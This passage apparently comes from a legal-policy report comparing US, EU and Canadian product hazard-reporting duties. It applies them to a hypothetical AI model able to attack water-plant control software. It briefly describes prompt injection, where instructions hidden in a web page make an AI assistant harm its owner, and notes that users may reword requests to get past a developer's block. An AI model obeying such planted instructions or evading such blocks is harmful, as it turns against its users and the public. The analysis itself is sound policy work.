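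A report on this ground may leave the regulator with less power to act. CPSC can order a recall under section 15 only if there is a substantial product hazard, which requires either a defect or a broken rule. Without one of these, CPSC has the information but can't order a recall under that section, although it can ask a court to act against an imminently hazardous product. This arrangement might be sensible for AI, because an official who knows about the ability could help the plants prepare without first having to prove that anything is wrong with the model.

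### Dangerous products in the European Union

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation does not require a defect either. A safe product is one that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, presents no risk, or only the minimum risks that go with its use and are acceptable given a high level of protection for consumers. Any other product counts as dangerous. A sharp knife is safe under this definition because some risk of cuts goes with using a knife. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give knives as an example of a product that may need no safety instructions, because consumers know the risks well.

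Article 9(8), the duty to report before injury, applies to every dangerous product, with no further test of seriousness. A heater that could cause a minor burn is reportable if the risk of that burn exceeds the minimum risk of using a heater. The report goes to the authorities in every member state where the product has been available, with details of the risk and any corrective measures already taken.

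Article 20 requires manufacturers to report accidents that cause death or serious effects on health, even temporary ones. They must notify the country where the accident happened, even if they believe the product is safe. Hazards therefore become reportable at a lower level of harm than accidents do.

When judging safety, a manufacturer must consider some factors that are especially relevant to AI, including a product's learning functions and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, among them separate items that change or complete how it works. Tools that let a model attack control software are such items, so a manufacturer could not confine its assessment to the model as first released. However, under the Regulation a product is not dangerous merely because a safer version is feasible or a competitor sells one. The American argument that the developer could have restricted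 the ability would therefore not be enough by itself to show that a model is dangerous in Europe.

The harder problem in the test case is whose safety counts. The Regulation defines a safe product in terms of the health and safety of consumers, and a consumer as anyone acting outside their trade or profession. A family drinking tap water fits this definition, though it may never have used the model. The developer would reply that the Regulation protects people from products they use or come near, and doesn't cover an attack on a distant pumping station. The Commission advises companies to take account of the precautionary principle when they report signs of danger, which is a reason to report when in doubt but doesn't settle whether harm to the family counts.

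### From a danger to a risk level

European authorities have a method for deciding how serious a risk is. The method matters mainly when they alert each other, and a manufacturer's duty under Article 9(8) does not depend on the result. Under European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), officials describe how the product could lead to harm in at least three and at most five steps. They give each step a probability, multiply the probabilities together, and grade the harm from 1 (first aid is enough) to 4 (death or severe disability). They then read the level of risk from this grid:

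| Chance of harm during the product's life | Harm level 1 | Harm level 2 | Harm level 3 | Harm level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 percent | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
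| Over 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Over 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Aroma's juicers show how the method works, although the company sold them in the United States. With 23 complaints about 30,000 to 40,000 juicers, roughly 1 in 1,500 is known to have failed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pieces hit somebody in 1 in 4 failures and that 1 in 10 hits causes permanent damage to a hand. The chance of that injury over a juicer's life is 1/1,500 × 1/4 × 1/10, or 1 in 60,000. Permanent loss of function is level 3 harm, so the grid gives a medium risk.

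Officials must calculate the risk of each scenario separately and use the highest result. If half of the hits cause a cut that needs a hospital visit but heals within six months, the chance is 1 in 12,000 and the harm is level 2. That risk is low, so the product's overall level remains medium. However, missing information can change the result. If only 1 in 10 owners of a burst juicer complained, the chance of permanent damage rises to 1 in 6,000 and the risk becomes high. If doctors also rate the damage as severe disability, which is level 4, the risk becomes serious.

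Officials can presume a serious risk without calculating it if a product is linked to probable harm at level 3 or 4 and people cannot reasonably be expected to protect themselves, or if the company has already recalled the product. Someone using a juicer can't tell that it is about to burst, so officials might well treat the risk as serious whatever the grid shows.

The method works poorly for the test case. Suppose 100 million people use the model, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that one of them will use it to kill somebody before the developer retires it. If the product is the model as a whole, a 1 in 20 chance of death is a serious risk. But the risk is low if the product is each customer's access to the model, because the chance per product is then 1 in 2 billion, even though the danger to the public is the same. The grid omits the number of units, which CPSC treats as a separate factor.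 Its scale also ends at level 4, so an attack that kills a thousand people gets the same rating as one that kills a single person. A version for AI would have to measure the total harm that all uses of a model could cause.

### Canada's defects and characteristics

The *Canada Consumer Product Safety Act* (2010) comes closest to covering an AI capability. Section 14 requires companies to report an "incident", which it defines broadly enough to include hazards. An incident can be an event that caused death or serious harm to health, or that could reasonably have been expected to. It can also be a "defect or characteristic" that may reasonably be expected to cause such harm, or a wrong or missing label or instruction that may do so. A recall or other safety measure by a foreign entity or a Canadian provincial body also counts.

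Health Canada's *Industry Guide on Mandatory Reporting under the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act* gives examples of problems that companies must report even though no one was hurt. In one, a stroller's wheel shaft breaks and the baby's head stops a few centimeters from the pavement, which counts as a near miss. In another, a customer complains of cracked plastic on a high chair's buckle, and the manufacturer finds a possible fault in its production process. The company must report this because a child could fall, even though none has.

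The word "characteristic" makes section 14 broader than "defect" alone would. Health Canada describes a defect as something that causes weakness or failure, and a characteristic as something inherent in a product's contents, construction, finish or design. A knife's sharpness is a characteristic that may reasonably be expected to injure people seriously, so section 14, read literally, would require every company that sells knives to report them.

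Health Canada avoids this result with an exception. Companies "do not currently have to report" events that are an expected part of a product's normal use, such as a cook cutting herself. The exception comes from the regulator's guide, not section 14, and "currently" implies that Health Canada could withdraw it.

Another part of the Government of Canada's Act bans the sale of any product that is a "danger to human health or safety", which means an unreasonable hazard. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that chain saws and kitchen knives were reasonable dangers because the danger was part of their utility. Section 14, which sets out the reporting duty, doesn't contain the word "unreasonable", so a company may have to report a product that it remains free to sell. This is a useful precedent for AI because a duty to report a capability need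 not imply that the model should leave the market.

In the test case, the model's ability to exploit control software would count as a characteristic whether or not it is a fault. Section 14 also refers to harm to "an individual", so the victim need not be the buyer. The remaining question is whether the ability "may reasonably be expected" to kill or seriously harm someone. That test is stricter than the American "could create", and the developer would point out that no harm will follow unless a criminal chooses to cause it. The false risk assessment might also support a report, by analogy with incorrect information on a label, although a label normally reaches the person in danger.

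The word "characteristic" in the Canadian wording covers products whose danger comes from what makes them useful, such as knives. A duty limited to defects would leave these products out, but under the Canadian wording the regulator has to exempt them. Every powerful general-purpose model has some inherent ability that could contribute to a death, so a duty based on characteristics alone would cover all of them all the time. An AI regulator would therefore have to write many more exemptions than Health Canada has.

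### Foreseeable misuse and deliberate crime

All three legal systems expect companies to plan for people using a product wrongly. CPSC considers foreseeable misuse when deciding whether a product has a defect and when judging how severe the risk is. The European definition of a safe product covers reasonably foreseeable use, and the European Commission warns manufacturers that someone may bite soap that looks like a cupcake. Health Canada's *Industry Guidance* advises companies to design for all the ways people may use a product, including foreseeable misuse.

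The people in these examples misuse products by mistake. For AI, the question is whether "foreseeable misuse" also includes using a product to hurt strangers deliberately. The phrase can be read that way, because whether a company can foresee misuse doesn't depend on whether the misuse is innocent. A developer that tests its model for hacking ability, for example, has shown that it foresees misuse by hackers.

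Other wording suggests a narrower scope. CPSC refers to "consumer misuse" when deciding what counts as a defect. Health Canada's *Risk Assessment Framework Summary* includes departures from the manufacturer's instructions only if a reasonable person might engage in them, which excludes an attack on a waterworks. European officials start their risk assessment with an intended user and measure the hazard by its effects on users. American regulators might have had to settle the matter for firearms, but Congress excluded firearms from the definition of a consumer product.

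The European Regulation requires manufacturers to consider the cybersecurity features needed to protect a product from "malicious third parties", if their interference could make it unsafe. This provision concerns outsiders who take over a product, such as a burglar who hacks a smart lock. An AI comparison would be an attacker who hides instructions in a web page so that a consumer's AI assistant does something harmful to its owner. The test case differs because the attacker is a customer who doesn't interfere with the model, and the model works as it should.

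If the reporting duty covered criminal use, American companies still would not have to report every hammer and every bottle of drain cleaner. A hammer is useful, its danger is obvious and no harmless version exists, so CPSC's factors would excuse it. Over-reporting is a greater concern under Canada's "characteristic", which has no such weighing built in. In either country, an AI law that borrowed the words "foreseeable misuse" would need to include deliberate attacks expressly, because they are most of what makes a hacking ability dangerous and a court would otherwise have to decide whether the words cover them.

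### Whether standalone software is a consumer product

It is doubtful that an AI model counts as a product under American law, though the comparison so far has treated it as one. The Consumer Product Safety Act, as published by GovInfo, applies to "any article, or component part thereof" that companies make or distribute for consumers. The Congressional Research Service calls the definition broad, but "article" does not easily describe a model that customers use through a website and never possess.

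Disputes about house wiring and plumbing help show when a component counts as a consumer product. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Navigating the Definition of Consumer Product* (2019) describes a court decision under which CPSC's authority depends on whether companies distribute a component to consumers as a distinct article. It also suggests that if something works only as part of an integrated system, a company can argue that the system is not a consumer product. An AI developer could make the same argument about a model that depends on servers and software the customer never receives.

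CPSC staff have treated AI as a part of other products. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products*, a staff report that the Commission had not reviewed or accepted, recommends a program to identify hazards from AI in consumer products. There would be little doubt that product law covers a juicer whose software made it spin too fast, since the juicer is an article, but much more doubt that it covers a standalone model.

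Canada's definition uses the word "product" rather than "article". It covers a product, including its components, that an individual may reasonably be expected to obtain for non-commercial use. A chatbot subscription for home use could fit, but the definition doesn't mention software, and a model sold only to businesses would fall outside it.

The European position is clearer. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "product" as any item, tangible or not, and expressly includes apps, software and chatbots. The guidelines are not binding, and the Regulation does not cover services, though it covers products that consumers use in the course of a service. The Commission also counts risks to mental health, such as depression, anxiety and poor sleep. A developer that learned its chatbot was likely to cause depression in some users might already have to report this under Article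 9(8), before anyone became ill.

The AI Act may nevertheless remove that duty for developers of frontier models. The European Union's Regulation gives way to more specific EU product legislation, and the Commission expects the Regulation to cover the safety risks of "low-risk" AI products. Article 20 of the Regulation still applies to products under such legislation, but Article 9 does not. If the AI Act counts as such legislation for a frontier model, the Regulation would still require the developer to report an accident, but not to report a danger before it causes injury.

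## When the duty starts and what happens to the report

Suppose product-safety law applies to the model in the test case, and on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer at the developer sees in a test log that the model has broken into a working copy of a pump controller. The engineer has never dealt with a regulator, and her manager wants the test repeated. The law must specify when the company, and not just one employee, knows enough to report, and how long it then has to file the report.

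### How much the company must know

An American company must report once it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a dangerous defect or creates an unreasonable risk. The duty applies even if the company hasn't reached that conclusion itself, as long as a reasonable person could. CPSC tells companies not to wait for certainty or accurate estimates of the risk, and warns that the duty may begin with the first information about a possible hazard. If the information indicates that a defect could cause or contribute to a death, the company must report unless it has investigated and determined that the information is not reportable.

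Under the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer must act when it "considers or has reason to believe" that its product is dangerous. "Considers" covers a company that privately thinks its product is dangerous, however weak its reasons. "Has reason to believe" works much like the American test, except that it depends on the information in the manufacturer's possession. The Regulation partly makes up for that limit by requiring manufacturers to investigate safety complaints and keep their technical documentation, including any test reports, up to date.

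One success in the engineer's log might not meet either standard. The copy of the controller might have had a weak password that no real plant would use, for example. If her colleagues repeat the attack on a more faithful copy, the developer will find it hard to argue that the information supports no conclusion about danger. It could still argue that the ability is neither a defect nor an unreasonable risk.

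Some duties start only with actual knowledge. A European online marketplace must report the dangerous products it knows about, and a manufacturer's time for reporting an accident runs from the moment it knows of it. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. That word suits a capability less well than a break-in, which happens on a particular day and which somebody notices. A model may succeed once in 200 attempts in March and ten times in 200 in April, after the testers have improved its tools, so it may be unclear when they discovered the capability.

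### Whose knowledge counts

American law deals with this through imputed knowledge, which is knowledge the law treats a company as having. Under CPSC's rules, a company has information once it reaches an official or employee who can reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. The engineer qualifies, so the developer has the information on March 1 even if its chief executive has heard nothing. CPSC also treats the company as knowing whatever a reasonable person in its position would know, including what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care.

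The second rule matters most when a warning comes from outside. Suppose a security researcher had emailed the same finding to the developer's customer support desk in January and nobody replied. The person who read the email may not have understood it, but a careful company would have passed it to its security staff, who could have confirmed it within days. CPSC could therefore date the company's knowledge from January.

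CPSC lists the information that companies should evaluate, such as engineering data, results from independent laboratories, complaints and relevant experience abroad. Companies already have most of this information or receive it from others. The rule therefore doesn't clearly reach a developer that never gave its model the new tools and so never learned what the model could do with them.

*United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2016), a case in the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, shows what counts as evidence that a company knew of a hazard. Applica, which Spectrum later acquired, sold Black & Decker coffeemakers with glass carafes whose handles broke off, sometimes spilling hot coffee on the person pouring. Applica's directors and lawyers regularly reviewed daily complaint summaries from an outside call center. In March 2009 a staff engineer examined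 a returned carafe and suggested that thin, brittle plastic might be to blame, and the company soon ordered a stronger handle. It reported to CPSC in April 2012, after about 1,600 complaints. The judge thought the duty to report had arguably begun by May 2009, when the company knew of 60 broken handles and four burns. An AI developer would leave similar evidence in dated test logs, internal messages and changes to its safety filters.

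### The American timetable

The Consumer Product Safety Act says "immediately", which CPSC interprets as within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. It also allows some time for the information to travel through the company and for an investigation. Weekends and holidays don't count, so the latest dates in the test case would be these:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
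| Monday, March 1 | The engineer sees the result | None: the company now has the information |
| Monday, March 8 | The result reaches the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting | Normally no more than 5 days |
| Monday, March 22 | The company finishes investigating whether it must report | 10 days, unless it can show that it reasonably needed longer |
| Tuesday, March 23 | The company makes an initial report | 24 hours |
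| Thursday, March 25 | The company confirms the report in writing, if it first reported by telephone | 48 hours |

These dates assume that each period starts when the previous one ends. If the ten days ran from the moment the engineer saw the result, the report would be due on March 16.

The company may also have to report before its investigation is over. CPSC allows time to investigate only when the information is not clearly reportable. If a repeat test on March 10 removes any reasonable doubt, the 24 hours start then and the report is due on March 11. A company gains nothing by investigating slowly, because after ten days CPSC treats it as having considered everything a diligent investigation would have found.

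Ten working days may be too few to establish what an AI model can do, but the initial report can be brief. In it, the company identifies the product and its maker and describes the possible defect and the risk of injury, as far as it reasonably can. It then files a full report with test results, the number of units and its plans to correct the problem, which it must update as it learns more. This arrangement would suit capability findings well, because a developer could first report that its model may be able to attack control software, and later explain how reliably the model does so and how much help it needs.

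### "Immediately" in Europe and 15 days in California

The European Regulation also requires manufacturers to report "immediately", but it has no such timetable and sets aside no days for investigation. A manufacturer that wants to repeat a test before reporting would have to argue that it did not yet have reason to believe the product was dangerous.

California's deadline is closer to CPSC's 24-hour deadline than it looks. If SB 53 covered capability findings and the developer "discovered" this one on March 1, its report would be due on March 16, a week before the table's latest date for an initial report to CPSC. But if the developer discovered it only when its lawyers finished their analysis on March 22, the report would be due on April 6. The date therefore depends heavily on whose knowledge counts, a question CPSC's regulation settles. New York's law partly deals with the problem, because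 its 72 hours can also start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief.

SB 53 also lets a developer file an amended report if it learns more after filing its first, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Who must report, and when another firm's report is enough

In the United States, the duty falls on manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. Retailers and distributors can meet it by writing to the manufacturer about the danger and sending a copy to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). A retailer that learns of the danger from the manufacturer must report it unless the manufacturer says that CPSC already has a report.

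A company is excused from reporting only if it actually knows that CPSC's staff have received the information a report requires, or if the staff have told it that they have enough. Spectrum argued that CPSC was adequately informed because the agency had itself forwarded eight complaints about broken handles, each with a reminder of the duty to report. Spectrum lost, rightly, because eight complaints gave CPSC little idea that the company had more than a thousand. By the same reasoning, a newspaper story about one user's success in attacking a controller would not excuse a developer from reporting.

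European law specifies in more detail who must report. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025) give the example of a distributor that learns its teething necklaces break easily into pieces that could choke a small child. The distributor must make sure the authorities know of the danger, but it need not notify them itself if the manufacturer or importer already has. An importer must report a dangerous product even if it discovers the danger before putting the product on sale. The Commission does not let competitors and other outsiders submit notifications through the Gateway.

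The European Union also treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, at least for the part it has changed. A modification, which can be digital, counts as substantial only if it affects safety in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Consumers who modify a product for their own use do not become manufacturers. Treating modifiers as manufacturers could be useful for AI because a firm that connects another company's model to hacking tools and sells the combination may be the first to discover what the two can do together. That firm would then have to report as a manufacturer.

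SB 53, by contrast, requires only the frontier developer to report, not firms that build on its model. Members of the public may report a critical safety incident, and the Office of Emergency Services may review their reports. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the Office can also designate a federal reporting standard as sufficient, so that a developer complying with it doesn't have to report separately to California.

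### Whether the American standard is too vague

Manufacturers have objected that nobody can know in advance what the phrases "reasonably supports the conclusion" and "could create" require. Trade groups objected to SB 53 on similar grounds, so how courts have answered the manufacturers is relevant to any AI law with a general standard.

In *United States v. Mirama Enterprises*, the decision about Aroma's juicers, Aroma argued that the government had to prove the juicers were actually defective before a court could penalize the company for not reporting them. Kozinski disagreed, because information about a possible defect is enough to trigger the duty, and the report lets CPSC find out whether the defect exists. A company that doesn't report therefore can't defend itself by proving later that its product was safe.

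Spectrum argued in the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin that the reporting duty was too vague. Almost anything "could" be hazardous, it said, so envelope makers would have to report paper cuts in case a hemophiliac used an envelope. The court called Spectrum's due process argument close to frivolous and advised uncertain companies, "when in doubt, report". But the doubt must be concrete and based on such things as the potential hazard, the number of defects and injuries reported, and the number of products sold. The judge reasoned that Congress had deliberately accepted some unnecessary reports because manufacturers can easily get the relevant information and consumers can't get it at all. He also pointed out that many criminal laws depend on equally general terms, such as "substantial risk".

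Spectrum also argued that CPSC's past decisions had misled it. One of Applica's earlier coffeemakers had failed 531 times and burned 45 people, yet CPSC had decided no action was necessary. The judge replied that a company's duty to report begins at a lower level of danger than CPSC requires to find a substantial product hazard. Outside the Fast Track program, fewer than 20 percent of section 15(b) reports end in such a finding.

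Nilan Johnson's *7th Circuit Affirms CPSA Penalties Against Spectrum Brands, Inc* reports that the Seventh Circuit, an appeals court, upheld the result on May 9, 2019. The appeal concerned timing rather than vagueness. Spectrum argued that the government had sued too late, because more than five years had passed since the duty first arose. The court held that a failure to report continues until the company reports or knows that CPSC has been adequately informed, so the five years had not begun in 2009. Each new complaint also gave the company a reason to reconsider. Under such a rule, a developer could not decide in March that its finding was not reportable and then never revisit the decision.

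These decisions give a legislature considerable room to use a general standard for AI, but the Wisconsin judge relied on things a company can count, such as complaints and injuries, and a capability finding usually comes with neither. The developer would have to count other things, such as how often the attack succeeds and how many people have access to the model. CPSC has also published examples, including the knife and the kite, that help companies apply its standard. A new AI regulator would have none at first, so the first developer it accused could argue more strongly than Spectrum that it lacked fair notice. Publishing worked examples before the duty took effect would remove much of that problem.

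### What a report costs the company

A company may be more willing to report a hazard if it can do so without admitting to a defect. CPSC lets a company deny in its report that its information supports the conclusion that the product is defective or unreasonably dangerous. If the company later agrees to a corrective plan, the plan can include a similar denial.

This right to deny would be particularly useful for AI. The developer in the test case could argue for months about whether an ability to attack control software is more like a knife's edge or a kite's conductive coating. The right would let it send the facts to the regulator first and argue afterwards. SB 53 instead requires a developer to give the reasons an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is easier for an event than for a capability whose danger is in dispute.

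The Consumer Product Safety Act gives only limited protection against the use of a report in court. When a company reports that a product breaks certain rules, prosecutors can't base criminal charges under the Federal Hazardous Substances Act on the report, unless the offense involves an intent to defraud or mislead. The full report must include a chronology that begins with the first information the company received, so a company that reports late has to provide evidence of its own delay.

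Section 6(b) of the Act protects the company's reputation. CPSC may not publish a section 15(b) report unless it has formally alleged that the product is a substantial hazard, accepted a written settlement, obtained the company's consent or found that public health and safety require disclosure. Before CPSC issues a press release that identifies a manufacturer, it must normally give the manufacturer notice and a chance to comment. Congress shortened the notice period from 30 days to 15 in 2008. As a result of these protections, consumers may keep using a product while the company and CPSC discuss what to tell them.

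The Fast Track program gives a further incentive to companies that are ready to recall a product promptly. CPSC's staff don't decide whether the product is a substantial hazard, so the company avoids an official finding against it. Spectrum chose Fast Track in 2012, after customers brought a class action over the carafes. In a letter to CPSC quoted by the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, Spectrum called its request a "strategic response to a lawsuit without merit". The government still sued the company later over its delay in reporting.

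### Publicity in Europe and secrecy in California

A European manufacturer has less control over what the public learns. It has to warn consumers at the same time as it informs the authorities, and it can hardly deny the danger, because the duty arises from having reason to believe the product is dangerous. But access to the notification itself is limited. According to the European Commission, businesses see only their own notifications on the portal, and each national authority sees only those addressed to its country.

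The next steps under the European Union's Regulation are much more public. If the product presents a serious risk, the national authority must enter the corrective measures in the Safety Gate Rapid Alert System within four working days after they are taken. The Commission then has four working days to check the entry before passing it on to the other member states. A public website carries selected information from these alerts. The public should generally be able to learn which product is affected, what the risk is and what has been done about it, though authorities may withhold information to protect an investigation.

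California reveals much less. Critical safety incident reports are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists can't get them through a records request. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass reports on, but must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027 the Office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines information from the incidents and leaves out names. Such a report might show how many incidents developers had reported, but it would be of little use to a water company that needed prompt warning of one of them.

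The secrecy makes more sense for AI than it would for heaters. If a heater can catch fire, publicity protects people because each owner can unplug it, and an arsonist learns nothing useful. If a regulator announces that a public AI model can break into waterworks, attackers may be able to act on the news first. They already have access to the model, and they now know that it is worth trying. The waterworks have to wait for the maker of their software to find and fix the flaws. Even an announcement without technical details could make things worse for a few weeks. Some ordinary products raise the same problem. A notice that a popular bicycle lock opens with a magnet would warn owners, but it would also show thieves how to open the lock.

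Complete secrecy also has drawbacks. Criminals may discover the ability on their own, and then only the plant operators would be uninformed. Outsiders also have difficulty holding a regulator to account if it never publishes anything. In the test case, the sensible course is to tell different people at different times. The software's maker needs the details of the flaws at once. Plant operators need enough information to disconnect or watch their most exposed equipment. The public could learn of the finding once the developer has restricted the ability or the plants have installed repairs. CPSC's system separates the report from the public warning, which makes it a better starting point for AI than the European duty to warn consumers immediately.

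### Recalling a model

In product law, a report often leads to a recall. The European Union defines a recall as a measure to get a product back from consumers, and a withdrawal as a measure to stop a product still in the supply chain from reaching them. Both definitions assume that the product is an object in a particular place.

If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can do better than a recall, because it can act for every customer at once by switching the model off, returning to an earlier version or blocking requests that involve control software. Applica, by contrast, kept shipping coffeemakers with the old handle until its stock ran out, and the ones already in kitchens stayed there for another three years. A block is less certain than a shutdown, because users may get past it by rewording their requests, but the developer can watch for such attempts and adjust.

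A developer can remedy the hazard quickly, which raises a question that has rarely come up in product law. The developer might block the ability on the afternoon of March 1, before any report is due, and conclude that it no longer has a dangerous product to report. Under CPSC's approach, the duty arises when the developer receives the information, so the repair should not cancel it. There are good reasons for that result in the test case. The model was public for four months, and somebody may have used the ability without the developer noticing. The flaws in the control software are still there, and another company's model may be able to find them too.

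Published weights are a much harder case. The developer can remove the files from its own website, much like a withdrawal, but anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and sharing them. Returning a digital copy achieves nothing if the user keeps another, and the developer can't check whether users have deleted theirs. It may not know who they are, although CPSC expects a full report to include the number of units consumers have and, on request, the purchasers' names. The developer could release a safer version, but people who want the dangerous ability have little reason to install it.

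A report about published weights therefore mainly helps people other than the model's users. The regulator can't get the copies back, but it can ask the software's maker to repair the flaws and tell the waterworks which equipment to disconnect in the meantime. It must also be more careful about publicity than with a hosted model, because the developer can't restrict the ability before attackers read the announcement.

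## Whether companies report in time, and whether the duty discourages testing

A hazard-reporting duty protects people only if companies report promptly and a regulator acts on the reports. American companies have had this duty for half a century, yet some have reported a hazard only after a customer died. A less visible problem is that the duty may discourage companies from looking for hazards, because they must report what they find. This could be a worse problem for AI than late reporting, since a developer often learns of a dangerous capability only by testing for it.

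### What recall figures show

CPSC keeps most section 15(b) reports confidential, so outsiders must judge the duty mainly by the recalls and public warnings that follow. CPSC (2026) counted a record 542 of these in the year to January 2026 and recalled about 26 million products. *Safe At Home in 2025* (Murray 2025), a study for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, counted 305 recalls in 2024 and 63 warnings about products whose makers had refused a recall. The CPSC and Murray totals aren't quite comparable, because CPSC's growth figure implies about 410 recalls and warnings for the previous year, while Murray's counts add up to 368.

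By Murray's count, 92 of the products recalled in 2024 had caused an injury or death, so roughly 70 percent of the recalls came before any known injury. That share probably overstates how often companies report a hazard before anything goes wrong, because some of those recalls followed fires or breakages that hurt nobody, and others may have begun with CPSC's own tests. A hazard that a company keeps to itself doesn't appear in the figures until somebody else finds it. Some recalls also came very late. Fisher-Price recalled more than two million infant swings in October 2024, after five babies died between 2012 and 2022.

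European figures have a similar limitation. The European Commission counted 4,137 alerts that national authorities entered in Safety Gate in 2024, but many alerts come from inspections, so the total doesn't show how many manufacturers reported hazards themselves, or when.

### Gree's dehumidifiers

Some dehumidifiers that Gree, a Chinese manufacturer, sold in the United States overheated and caught fire. Two executives of its American business, Charley Loh and Simon Chu, knew that customers had complained of fires and that tests had shown defects. According to prosecutors, they withheld this information from CPSC for at least six months while the company kept selling the machines.

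Gree recalled more than two million dehumidifiers in September 2013. By late 2016, CPSC had linked them to more than 450 fires and $19 million in property damage. Gree agreed that year to pay a civil penalty of $15.45 million, partly for reporting late and partly for misleading CPSC's staff. In 2021 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a crime, and the Gree companies agreed to pay $91 million and compensate victims of the fires.

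On November 16, 2023, a jury convicted the two executives of conspiracy and failure to report. The *In Compliance Magazine* article "CPSC Gets Aggressive about Failure to Report" calls the case the first criminal prosecution for failing to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act. In 2025 a judge sentenced both men to more than three years in prison.

The company had to pay $91 million, over five times the present maximum civil penalty, and no company can treat the threat of prison as a business expense. But prosecutors had unusually good evidence, because the executives had both complaints and test results. A developer with only an ambiguous test result would be much harder to convict.

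### Peloton's Tread+

Peloton's Tread+ was a treadmill with a raised belt that could pull a child, a pet or an object under the back of the machine. Peloton began receiving reports of this in December 2018, and people were being injured by 2019. It reported to CPSC on March 4, 2021. By then it knew of about 150 incidents, including 13 injuries and the death of a child.

On April 17, CPSC warned families with small children to stop using the treadmill. Peloton called the warning misleading and said the machine was safe if owners followed the instructions, but on May 5 it recalled about 125,000 treadmills. In January 2023 it agreed to pay $19.065 million, of which $16.025 million was for late reporting and the rest for distributing treadmills after the recall.

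Peloton could have reported in 2019 and still argued that careless owners were to blame, since CPSC lets a company deny in its report that a product is defective. Its delay suggests that being allowed to deny a defect is not always enough to get a company to report. In Compliance Magazine describes other companies that changed a design or sent safety alerts to dealers, sometimes several times, without telling CPSC. They understood the problem well enough to act on it, just as an AI developer would if it quietly added a filter to block attacks on control software.

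### Whether the penalties are large enough

The current maximum civil penalty is $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, according to CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). CPSC must adjust these amounts for inflation every five years. The latest adjustment was due on December 1, 2026, but CPSC does not appear to have published it by December 5. The previous adjustment took effect in the January after it was due, so on the same timetable new amounts would not apply until 2027.

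The limit on the total penalty for a series of violations matters most. If every unreported unit is a violation, as the court's reasoning about Aroma's juicers implies, a company reaches the limit at 143 units, and selling more does not increase the penalty. Peloton's $16.025 million penalty for late reporting equaled the limit in force before 2022. The recalled treadmills cost about $4,295 each, so the penalty was roughly 3 percent of what customers had paid for them.

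Large penalties have nevertheless become more common. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, counted 59 civil penalties of all sizes from 2010 through 2019. *CPSC Compliance*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, counts at least five penalties above $15 million for late reporting since 2023. In 2026, CPSC announced a $16.875 million late-reporting penalty against Johnson Health Tech Trading over a treadmill that could make people fall.

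Some legislators want to remove the limit on penalties for a series of violations. The House sponsors of a November bill argue that current penalties are too weak to deter companies (Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection*, 2026). The Senate version would abolish the limit, raise the statutory amount for one violation from $100,000 to $250,000, and adjust for inflation every year, according to Senator Peter Welch (2026).

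California's SB 53 has the same weakness on a larger scale. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. If news of a dangerous capability could delay a contract or a product launch, the developer could easily gain more than that by not reporting it.

### Who reads the reports

CPSC has fewer people to handle reports than it did two years ago. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2023), a law firm's guide updated in April 2026, puts the agency's staff at about 545 in fiscal year 2024 and says the agency's 2026 budget request would pay for 459. The 2027 request keeps that number, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026).

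The Commission's legal position is also uncertain. It can have five members and normally needs three to act. President Trump removed its three Democrats in May 2025. A federal court reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court allowed the removals to take effect again in July while the case continued, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*. The two remaining members, both Republicans, voted to delegate nearly all of the Commission's powers to its chairman, and one of them then left in August. As of April 2026, no court had decided whether the delegation was lawful. A company facing a penalty could argue that nobody had authority to impose it.

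The Senate held a hearing on nominations to the CPSC in June 2026, and the National Consumers League (2026) wrote a letter for it. In October, Peter Feldman was still acting chairman, and the CPSC acknowledged that its inspector general still listed managing resources among the agency's challenges.

The agency is still active. It issued a record number of recalls and warnings during this period, and in November 2026 a federal court in Maryland ruled for it in what CPSC (2026) called a landmark case about online sales. But recall totals don't show how long a report waits before a qualified person reads it. For a capability finding, this delay could matter more than the filing deadline, because a warning doesn't help the waterworks if it goes unread for six weeks.

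### Too many reports

CPSC encourages companies to report when in doubt, so it receives many reports about products that turn out not to need a recall. According to GAO, CPSC had 1,000 active investigations of possible product defects from 2016 through 2019, and 131 of them led to voluntary corrective action. These figures are only a rough measure of over-reporting, because some investigations began with complaints or hospital records instead of company reports.

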